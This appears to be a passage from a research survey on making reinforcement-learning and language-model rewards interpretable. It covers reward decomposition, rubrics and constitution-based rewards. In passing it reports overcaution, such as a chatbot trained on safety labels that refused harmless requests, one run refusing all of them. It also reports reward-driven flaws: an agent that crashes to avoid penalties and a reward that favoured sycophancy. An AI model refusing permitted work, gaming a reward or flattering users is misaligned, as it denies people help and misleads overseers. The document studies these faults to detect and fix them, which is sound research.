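This holds because numbers can be added in any order. A return is the sum of rewards over many steps, and each reward is the sum of several parts, so one can total each part over all the steps and then add the totals. It also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

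Suppose the coffee robot has reached the desk with 96 steps left. It can put the cup down now, which ends the run, or it can wait and then follow the best policy, which delays delivery until the last step.

| Part | Value of putting the cup down | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1 | 96 | +95 |
| Steadiness | 0.5 | 48 | +47.5 |
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 21.5 | 164 | +142.5 |

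The last column shows that the robot waits to collect the closeness and steadiness rewards, and that waiting does not reduce its delivery reward. This would not be obvious from a list of the three terms or from the two totals.

### Which policy the parts describe

Researchers first split rewards to make learning faster. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each part of the reward to a separate subagent, which learned its own values for each action. The system then chose the action with the highest total value. They found that this system can reach the best policy if the subagents use Sarsa, which evaluates the policy the agent is actually following, but not if each subagent learns as though it will choose all later actions itself.

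The basic form of the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) nevertheless makes the second assumption. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) wanted values that a neural network could learn easily. In one test, an agent collected five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. The researchers gave each location its own reward, so each part of the network had to learn about only one fruit. HRA learned much better than a standard method that used the same network. The researchers acknowledged that summing the separate values does not generally give the best policy, but were willing to accept a good policy that was easier to learn.

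As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a robot has one cup of coffee and two people want it. Giving it to Ana earns a reward of 10, giving it to Ben earns 8, and either ends the run. Waiting earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Ana's part, own best policy | Ben's part, own best policy | Sum | Ana's part, best overall policy | Ben's part, best overall policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
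| Give to Ana | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Give to Ben | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If each part is calculated using its own best policy, Ana's part is calculated as if she will get the coffee after the wait, and Ben's as if he will. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 16.2, although there is only one cup. The robot waits, faces the same choice again and never delivers anything. If both parts are calculated using the policy that maximises the total, waiting is worth 9 and the robot gives the cup to Ana.

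According to Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the earlier work used decomposition to speed up learning, and Erwig and colleagues drew on it for explanation in 2018. Explanation makes the choice of policy more important, because an agent can act well on inconsistent values while anyone who reads them is misled. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared the options. After each step, every method moves the value of a part towards

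r_c + γQ_c(s', a')

where r_c is the reward just received for that part, s' is the next state and a' is an assumed next action. The methods differ only in how they choose a'.

| Method | Assumed next action | What the learned values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for that part alone | A different policy for each part |
| HRA with random evaluation | A random action | An agent that acts at random |
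| Decomposed Sarsa | The action taken during training | The training policy, including its random exploration |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The best action for the total | The best overall policy |

van Seijen and colleagues got their best fruit-collecting results from the random version. Its parts add up correctly, but as explanations they would describe the rewards of wandering about.

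Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a method for teams of agents. They proved that when the values are stored in a table, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each part converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The assumed next action depends on all the parts, which complicates the proof because the target for each part may keep changing early in training. They showed that these changes stop after a finite number of updates, after which the standard argument applies.

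They then tested neural-network versions of HRA, Sarsa and drQ in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure that was small enough for them to calculate the correct values. The drQ and Sarsa versions learned the best policy and close to the correct values for each part, while the HRA version learned neither. In the square below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall. It valued this move by adding its value for gold, calculated as if it would fetch some gold after hitting the wall, to its value for treasure, calculated as if it would take the treasure. As with the cup of coffee, these two futures could not both happen, because taking the treasure would have ended the run and ruled out the gold.

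### Explaining one choice over another

A *reward difference explanation* compares two actions part by part. For each part, it subtracts the value of the rejected action from the value of the chosen one:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, chosen) − Q_c(s, rejected)

Positive differences are reasons for the choice and negative ones are reasons against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues display them as a bar chart.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can take a short route through a ward or a longer one around it. Compared with the longer route, the short one scores +5 for delivery time, +3 for battery use, +1 for wear on the wheels, −4 for disturbing patients and −2 for the risk of spills. The total is +3, so the robot goes through the ward.

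With a dozen parts, such a chart would be hard to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the drawbacks. Here the drawbacks total 6. Delivery time alone gives an advantage of 5, which is too small, but adding battery use raises it to 8. The explanation therefore includes these two advantages and leaves out wheel wear. A program can find the set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the drawbacks.

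The explanation also includes the drawbacks that make every chosen advantage necessary. Without its smallest chosen advantage, battery use, the robot would have only 5 in favour of the ward. The program looks for the fewest drawbacks that total more than 5. Disturbing patients accounts for only 4, so it must keep both drawbacks:

- Reasons for: delivery time (+5), battery use (+3)
- Reasons against: disturbing patients (−4), risk of spills (−2)

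In this case the shorter explanation leaves out only one of the five parts. It leaves out more when a few large parts determine the choice. If every difference is positive, both lists are empty, because there are no drawbacks to outweigh.

The method summarizes well why the agent chose an action, but it may omit what a critic of the reward most needs to see. Suppose the drawbacks were 5.5 for disturbing patients and 0.5 for spills. They would still total 6, but disturbing patients alone would exceed 5, so the explanation would omit spills, even if spills deserved a much larger penalty. Because the program measures importance by the agent's own numbers, it is especially likely to omit a consideration that the developer weighted too lightly. Someone checking the objective should therefore look at the full set of differences.

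### Faults that the split values revealed

Juozapaitis and colleagues also used these displays to examine agents that were learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The reward included penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing, and shaping rewards for factors such as speed and distance from the landing pad. The drQ and Sarsa agents landed safely. But even near the pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the explanation, as they generally did at other decisions.

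Whether that is a fault depends on the form of the shaping. Exact potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so its bar in a difference explanation would be zero. Long shaping bars therefore suggest that the shaping is not exactly potential-based or that the agent's value estimates are wrong.

The HRA agent preferred to crash. Its values showed that it left the engines off and ended the run early to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some of its values were also impossible. It predicted large positive totals for the speed part, which could give only penalties. The researchers traced this to the program that adjusts the network during training, which could produce small positive errors early on that later updates amplified. Splitting the values lets people catch such errors by checking the sign of a part that gives only penalties,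 which they can't do with a single total.

These were demonstrations by experts using their own tool. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* develops this use by building split values into a broad class of learning algorithms, so that designers can find out why training has failed.

### What each kind of splitting reveals

"Reward decomposition" can mean splitting the reward, splitting the value, or discovering parts in a reward given only as a total. Each gives the reader different information.

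A split reward shows which events the objective counts and how much each is worth, but not how often the agent expects them to happen. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost that has turned blue. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, although a reader who saw only the list of rewards might expect it to hunt ghosts.

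A split value includes those expectations but mixes them with the objective. The hospital robot's −4 for disturbing patients might mean an almost certain penalty of 4, or a one in ten chance of a penalty of 40. The −4 might also be a poor estimate. A nurse who thinks the figure is too small cannot tell from the bar whether to question the penalty, the prediction or the policy, so she would need the split reward as well.

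Milani and colleagues observe in their 2022 survey that work on reward decomposition mostly presents charts of Q-values. They also argue that people need more than these charts before they can act on them, such as a way to identify the training experiences behind each part's estimate.

Like any other display of a reward, neither kind of split can reveal what the reward leaves out, such as the harm of blocking wheelchairs.

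Discovering parts is a different problem, because the learner receives only the total and has to choose how to divide it. In *RD2*, Lin, Yang and colleagues present a method for doing this, meant to help agents learn from less experience. The parts it finds have no names. They also may not match the designer's reasons, because any reward can be split in infinitely many ways, as van Seijen and colleagues point out. The coffee robot's reward of 1.5 per step at the desk is 1 for closeness plus 0.5 for steadiness, but it could equally be split into two parts of 0.75, or into 2 and -0.5. A discovered split can be useful for training, but a reader should not treat it as a statement of what the objective rewards.

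Decomposition is of limited use for a reward model learned from preference labels, because such a model normally outputs one number. It has no named parts to track unless the developer builds them in beforehand, as some language model developers do by scoring attributes separately.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the update rules of HRA and RD2 side by side. RD2, which discovers its parts, assumes that the next action is the one that is best for the total. The values it learns for those parts therefore all refer to a single policy, even if nobody knows what to call them.

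### Recent extensions

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) extend decomposition by splitting expected outcomes by time step. They argue that a value compresses a long sequence of rewards into one number and hides when things happen. Their method explains an action by the outcomes to expect at each later step. For the coffee robot, the +95 for closeness would become 95 equal rewards, one for each step of waiting, which is a clearer sign of stalling than one large bar.

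*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) returns to the original purpose of faster learning. In its system, each part of a robot's reward has a separate value branch, and a language model selects rules for weighting the branches during training. If the weights change during training, the objective is harder to inspect in one respect, because a single list of parts and weights does not describe everything the agent was trained to do. A reader would also need a record of the changes.

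Research on explanations based on split rewards is still fairly limited. Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) counts 16 works that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards, many of which use decomposition. Several works combine reward bars with another kind of explanation, and user studies have tested some of these combinations.

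### Whether reward bars help people understand an agent

Three sets of user studies, two of them by overlapping teams, have tested decomposed values on people without expert knowledge. All three measured how well participants understood an agent. None gave participants a wrong reward and asked them to find the error, which is a question for studies in which people read the reward itself.

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding anyone who studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. Its reward had six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw reward bars, saliency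 maps, or both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Across all four groups, those who saw reward bars also scored better than those who did not. For example, 36 of the 46 participants who said the agent aimed to maximise its total score had seen the bars.

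The prediction results were less encouraging. No type of explanation gave the best predictions throughout, and accuracy did not improve with practice in any group. At several decisions where the agent's choice went against people's intuitions, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these, where the agent's own health mattered most, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly. At three others, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the mental effort of using both explanations as disproportionately high.

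Septon and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's priorities instead of its next action. They recruited 164 people online for a highway driving task and 164 for Ms. Pac-Man, and kept 127 and 159 after screening. Participants saw several agents with different rewards and judged which goal each agent put first in pairs such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Half the conditions included reward bars. Depending on the condition, the researchers either sampled the game situations at random from the agent's experience or chose them with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that summarises a policy by finding moments when the choice of action matters most.

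Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. Adding HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the bars gave no significant further improvement overall, but it appeared to help when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent with a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both explanations were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and randomly sampled situations and 26% for people with HIGHLIGHTS alone. Although reward bars improved people's answers, they did not make people more confident or satisfied than the video summaries did, so asking people whether an explanation helped would have missed the effect.

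As Septon and colleagues suggest, the task suited the bars unusually well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had determined the correct answers partly from the agents' split values, which the bars display. The result is therefore useful but modest, because it shows only that people can read a ranking from a chart.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined the bars, which show the agent's reasons for a choice, with videos of what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Their program forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it continue for several steps. The video shows this alternative beside what actually happened.

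The researchers ran two studies with the highway task. In the first, 147 recruits each saw one kind of explanation, and the analysis covered 115 of them. In the second, 50 people each saw all three kinds, and the analysis covered 49. Participants again judged which of two goals an agent prioritised.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
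| Videos of alternatives | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

The combination of bars and videos was significantly better than either alone in both studies. With the bars alone, people got more than half the comparisons wrong. Practice may have helped in the second study, where participants always used the combination last, but the first study did not have this problem. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination as their least favourite, and some found it confusing.

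In all three sets of studies, people saw the kinds of values that Juozapaitis and colleagues had criticised. Septon and colleagues trained each part using its own best action, as in HRA, and Amitai and colleagues built on the same architecture. The agents chose actions by the sum of the bars, but the bars were not necessarily accurate forecasts of the reward the agents would receive.

In the strategy game, some participants noticed such a discrepancy. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with decomposed Sarsa, so its values reflected the random attacks it made on friendly forces while exploring. After training, it stopped exploring and appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative, yet it still predicted heavy losses from friendly damage, even for many attacks on enemies. Eight of the 124 participants pointed out this unwarranted prediction, and all eight had seen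 reward bars. This is the closest the studies came to people finding a fault, but the fault was in the agent's predictions, since the reward for friendly damage was exactly what the researchers had intended.

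## Named attributes and rubrics as rewards for language models

Developers can build a language model's reward from named parts by scoring each response on attributes such as accuracy and readability, then taking a weighted sum of the scores, as in the care home's heating reward.

A language model or a trained network has to score attributes such as accuracy and readability, because no instrument measures them.

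Suppose a carer asks a chatbot how warm to keep a 90-year-old's bedroom. Response A is short and correct. Response B is more detailed but contains a factual error.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 9 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Detail | 0.3 | 3 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | +0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 6.8 | +0.2 |

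If the developer raises the weight on detail from 0.3 to 0.4, A scores 7.3 and B scores 7.6, so training now favours the response with the error. The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.34, where B's five-point lead in detail offsets A's leads in accuracy and readability. A nurse who saw this table could object that extra detail should never make up for a factual error, but a single score would not show her that it had.

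Existing methods differ in where the scores and weights come from, and in whether the sum is the whole reward.

### Compositional preference models

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 attributes by hand, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, and had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on each one. They added the response's length as a fourteenth attribute and rescaled the scores so that each attribute had an average of 0 and the same spread across the training data. The only parameters they trained were the 14 attribute weights, which they fitted to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. A reader can inspect these weights, which apply to every prompt, and the 14 scores for each response.

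The researchers fitted the weights once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a less powerful model. Some of the weights for one dataset were as follows:

| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
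| "Fail to consider context" | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Detail and factuality have similar weights for both scorers, but readability has a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other. Most of the attributes are positively correlated, which makes their individual weights unreliable.

The names can also mislead, so a reader needs the scoring instructions as well as the names and weights. The largest weight in the last column rewards responses that take the context into account, though the attribute's name suggests the opposite. The attribute is scored from 1 for ignoring the context to 10 for taking it into account.

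Individual scores also need checking. One response falsely claimed that a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century, and GPT-3.5 gave it a factuality score of 0.28, which is above average. Another response, which wrongly named Gian Lorenzo Bernini, received −0.85.

To compare reward models, Go and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. Another language model, Claude 2, then compared it with a response picked at random from the 16. On one dataset, the compositional model with Flan-T5 scores won 74% of these comparisons, and an ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5 won 59%. But a version that scored only helpfulness won 71%, so most of the advantage seems to come from asking a general-purpose language model for a judgement rather than from splitting that judgement up. An ordinary reward model trained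 on much more data won 83%.

There is better evidence that having few weights makes a reward harder to over-optimise. The researchers trained reward models on labels from a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and used the trained models to pick the best response from increasingly large pools. With Flan-T5 scores, the compositional model's average reward closely tracked the gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on both datasets, compared with 0.67 and 0.06 for the ordinary model.

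### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weight on safety is awkward, because safety matters more for a question about poisons than for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets new weights for each prompt. It adds a layer with 19 outputs, one for each attribute, to an ordinary neural reward model whose parameters stay fixed.

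This layer learns from numerical ratings in eight existing datasets. Ratings preserve information that preference labels lose, since a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. A second network, the gating network, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It learns from preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Most attribute scores rose with response length. Because the weights could not be negative, the total would also have favoured long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score. They chose the multiple that removed the correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, so a bias could remain on other kinds of prompts.

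The developers choose the datasets, which determine the attributes, and they also choose this correction. Training determines how the attributes are scored and weighted. For any one response, a reader can see all 19 scores and weights. If 60% of a high score came from length, for example, a developer could notice this and remove the length term. But the gating network is unreadable, so nobody can list in advance the weights it will give to new prompts.

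Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for repeating some attributes, relying on ratings spread unevenly across datasets, and lacking any test of whether the individual attribute scores are right. Like ArmoRM, their concept bottleneck reward model has weights that depend on the prompt. It uses ten attributes chosen by the researchers, and the response can affect the reward only through its scores on those attributes. GPT-4o judges which response in each pair is better on an attribute such as honesty or coherence. The network learns from these judgements and from overall preferences at the same time, and it estimates how uncertain each score is.

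Labelling 1,000 pairs on ten attributes would take 10,000 judgements, so the training program selects the labels predicted to reduce its uncertainty most. In experiments, it learned the attributes faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, while its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. A reader sees ten scores with their uncertainties and ten weights for the prompt. However, the study measured the accuracy of the attribute scores only by their agreement with GPT-4o, so it does not show that the model's "honesty" score matches what people mean by honesty.

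### Rule-based rewards

Researchers at OpenAI found that language models were more accurate when they answered specific yes-or-no questions than when they gave general ratings. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used this finding to design a reward for handling unsafe requests. They wrote simple propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", and rules for ranking combinations of these propositions. If the model should refuse a request, for example, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above complying.

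A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, together with the probabilities that the response is ideal, less good or unacceptable under the rules, give about 20 features φ for each type of request. The total reward is

R = score from a neural helpfulness model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A program fits the weights to synthetic examples so that, where possible, the total reward for a better response is at least 1 higher than for a worse one. This takes a few minutes on a laptop. People set the policy, the propositions, the rules and the grader's instructions. The researchers tuned those instructions on 518 responses they labelled themselves.

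A reader can see the propositions and their weights, but not what determines the helpfulness score. This also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the program fits them to correct the neural model's rankings. If the neural model already penalised judgmental language heavily, the weight on that proposition could be small even though the developers cared about it a great deal.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large chatbot. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which version had produced them:

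| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is an average that falls sharply if either percentage is low. Training on human labels made the chatbot safest but also made it refuse many harmless requests. In an earlier run, it had refused every harmless request in the test set because the labelled data contained too few refusals with low ratings. Using the rules directly as a reward removes the need to convey a policy through a balanced set of examples, but it requires a capable grader. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

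### Rubrics written for each prompt

The same propositions can cover many unsafe requests, but the criteria for a good answer to a medical question depend on the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and to label each item as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. These categories have hand-set weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the response satisfies each item, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items.

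A rubric with one item of each kind has a total weight of 2.9. A pitfall item is worded as something to avoid, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so a response that contains misinformation loses that item's 0.9. If it meets every other item, it earns 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. A response that misses only the essential item earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, as does one that misses only the important and optional items. A doctor could see from the weights that this reward ranks a response whose only failure is misinformation above one that misses only the essential item, and could judge whether that ranking is right for the question.

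Gunjal and colleagues also tested an implicit version, in which the judge reads the rubric with its category labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge combines the items itself, without a learned or hand-set formula. This version produced the best results overall, but it is harder to interpret than the explicit sum because a reader knows what the judge took into account but not how much each item mattered.

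The researchers used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain ratings. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings, 31.7% on ratings that compared the response with a reference answer, and 35.9% on rubrics based on a reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a reference answer. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. The main comparison used the same judge model in training and evaluation, which may have favoured responses suited to that judge.

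Each of these rubrics has only 7 to 20 items, but the medical training set has 20,000 prompts. The full objective therefore contains between 140,000 and 400,000 items, far too many for anyone to read. A single generic rubric would be short enough to read, but Gunjal and colleagues found that it worked less well because it missed what particular prompts required.

Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. In mathematics, a reward for the right final answer is equivalent to a one-item rubric, and it gives full credit to bad reasoning that happens to reach that answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning, and reports that combining answer checks with rubric rewards has outperformed using either alone.

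### Why a constitution is not yet an objective

A constitution is a document of principles that guides a model's training. Developers can show it to a language model, ask which of two responses fits it better, and train on the answers. The principles are readable, but they are not a reward function. Mu and colleagues point out that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI to decide what counts as harmful.

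A reward also needs a scale for each principle. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Constitutions to Control*, using the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. According to one passage, Claude should remain firm when someone presents a compelling argument for crossing one of its absolute limits. The researchers turned this into an item with three levels: 0 for holding firm, 1 for giving ground in words without crossing the line, and 2 for crossing it or coming close. In a weighted sum, giving ground in words is then penalized half as much as crossing the line, a ratio that the passage does not specify.

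A constitution can also require both helpfulness and caution without fixing their relative weight, so each judge that applies it may weigh them differently. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, while a refusal scores 0 for both. The reward favours the refusal only if it weights a point of harm more than three times as heavily as a point of helpfulness.

### From Claude's constitution to 329 items

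Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the constitution into sections and turn each into rubric items. Every item has a definition, a scale, the source passage and notes for the grader. The researchers wanted the set to cover a wide range of behaviour. They wanted each item to describe one behaviour, score higher the more of it a response shows, and be gradable from the information available. For example, they replaced an item for political balance with two that measure how fully a response develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, so that a response that argues both sides gets different scores from one that argues neither.

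Some behaviours are impossible to judge from one response. For example, praise for a poem may be sincere or sycophantic. For such items, the grader obtains a new response to the prompt with the user's opinion removed and measures how much the judgement changes. It tests for discrimination in the same way, by removing demographic details.

The final rubric has 329 items. Many describe behaviour that rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used an active set of 89. They kept items whose scores varied enough to distinguish responses, along with all the items they planned to adjust.

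The researchers tested three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of responses on the 89 items, then ranked the same responses by how well they matched the whole constitution. The researchers fitted 89 weights to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The initial weights therefore came from AI judgements, and the researchers later changed selected ones by hand. A reader can see the wording of each item, its weight, and its score for each response.

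### Changing the weights by hand

For each new set of weights, the researchers selected the highest-reward response to each prompt from a fixed pool, then trained the model to imitate the selected responses (supervised fine-tuning). This optimises the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new responses and can find ones that exploit the rubric. The researchers had also deliberately varied the responses in the pools, for example by requesting strong arguments for one political side. The results show that changing the weights can select training examples that change behaviour, but they don't show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

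In the political experiment, the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. This made all three models give more conservative answers, even on seven groups of topics that the researchers had kept out of training, such as abortion and guns. Across the settings, the models' political positions varied about as widely as those of existing models, according to the language model that judged the answers.

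The next experiment used requests for which the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made all three models more helpful and more harmful, even on categories of harmful request that were absent from training. The weights let the developers choose a balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new preference labels, but the two goals still conflicted.

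Changing the weight for one behaviour mostly did not change the other. Political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness more made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on short tests of knowledge and instruction following changed little across settings, though some trained models scored below their untrained versions.

### An incentive for sycophancy

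The fitted weights also showed that Gemma had misapplied Claude's constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's weight on the sycophancy item was positive, meaning that it tended to favour responses that deferred to the user's opinion. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the same document produced different objectives depending on which model applied it.

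The researchers corrected the reward by penalising two items: shifting towards the user's opinion and shifting away from it to appear independent. They then asked the trained models to rate a piece of writing out of five, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, although training had used poems and mathematical solutions. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors.

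This is an example of a reader finding and fixing an error in a learned reward before training on it. The error was easier to find and fix because the rubric already had an item called sycophancy and the researchers knew which sign its weight should have. They also tried a safeguard that does not depend on someone noticing an error. It prevents desirable behaviours from receiving negative weights and undesirable ones from receiving positive weights. The main results were similar with this restriction.

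### How a rubric limits label bias

A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) develops this idea for decisions such as hiring and university admissions, where models learn from past human evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document. Normally a neural network produces the numbers, and they have no names. In a *rubric embedding*, each number is the document's score on a criterion that experts defined.

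Suppose a woman and a man both score 7 out of 10 on every relevant criterion, but a biased committee used to rate women with those scores 6 and men with those scores 8. An ordinary embedding of their applications probably contains traces of gender, so a model trained on the committee's ratings can learn to predict 6 for her and 8 for him. A model given only the rubric scores must predict the same rating for both. Isley and colleagues found that rubric embeddings reduced disparities between groups and improved measures of the quality of the people selected.

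The protection depends on which criteria the rubric includes. If the rubric included uninterrupted employment, and more women than men had taken career breaks, the model could reproduce some of the bias by giving that criterion too much weight. Restricting the features also stops a model from learning legitimate considerations that the rubric omits.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the argument on rewards for language models. They asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, where women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. They then corrupted a growing share of the preference labels so that they favoured the stereotypical job. When neural reward models trained on these labels selected the training responses, the resulting language models made more stereotypical recommendations, even for films, which were not included in the training. With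 rubric rewards, the recommendations changed little.

The rubric's discrimination item explains much of this. It measures how much a recommendation changes when the person's gender is hidden, but not which gender benefits. A weight on it can therefore penalise unequal treatment but cannot specifically reward sending women to jobs that women usually hold. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, which may account for some of the stability. The neural models were fine-tuned only on job recommendations, while three-quarters of the rankings behind the rubric weights came from the other experiments and contained no added bias.

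### Accuracy compared with neural reward models

The most direct accuracy comparison is from 2024. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses, and the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. ArmoRM did slightly worse on easy conversations and much better on difficult conversations and reasoning. It had also learned from additional ratings and preferences, so its readable structure may not be the reason for the improvement. Reward models have advanced since then, so this result does not show how readable ones compare with today's best.

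Gunjal and colleagues later paired doctor-approved answers with deliberately altered versions and asked language models of various sizes to score both. Giving these judges a rubric improved their accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained most.

Gaebler and colleagues (2026) compared rubric rewards with recent neural reward models, but measured agreement rather than accuracy. For responses to potentially harmful requests, the rubric rewards fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. The reward fitted with GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower for political questions, feedback on writing and job recommendations.

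Low agreement could mean that a rubric reward is missing something important, or that the neural models share a fault, such as rewarding flattery, that the rubric reward does not have. Agreement scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers based their main conclusions on how the trained models behaved.

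## Reading a reward model that was trained as a neural network

A developer who already has a neural reward model, rather than a tree, program or rubric, needs a post hoc method to interpret it. Researchers have looked for explanations in four places: the inputs that change the network's score, its internal activity, the preference labels behind it, and the behaviour of a model trained on it.

Researchers can test how faithful such an explanation is in two ways. They can ask someone who has only the explanation to predict the scores of new examples. They can also change the supposed cause and check whether the score changes as expected. If the wall thermometer is, according to the explanation, the main influence on the care home's heating reward, then changing only its reading should change the reward. An explanation can sound convincing and fail both tests, so it matters who or what judged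 it.

### Saliency maps and altered images

A *saliency map* shows how sensitive a network's output is to each part of its input. The simplest kind uses the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel of an image. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.02, the derivative is about 2, and that pixel stands out on the map. An *occlusion map* is made by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes. This method suits large images, where a meaningful object covers many pixels.

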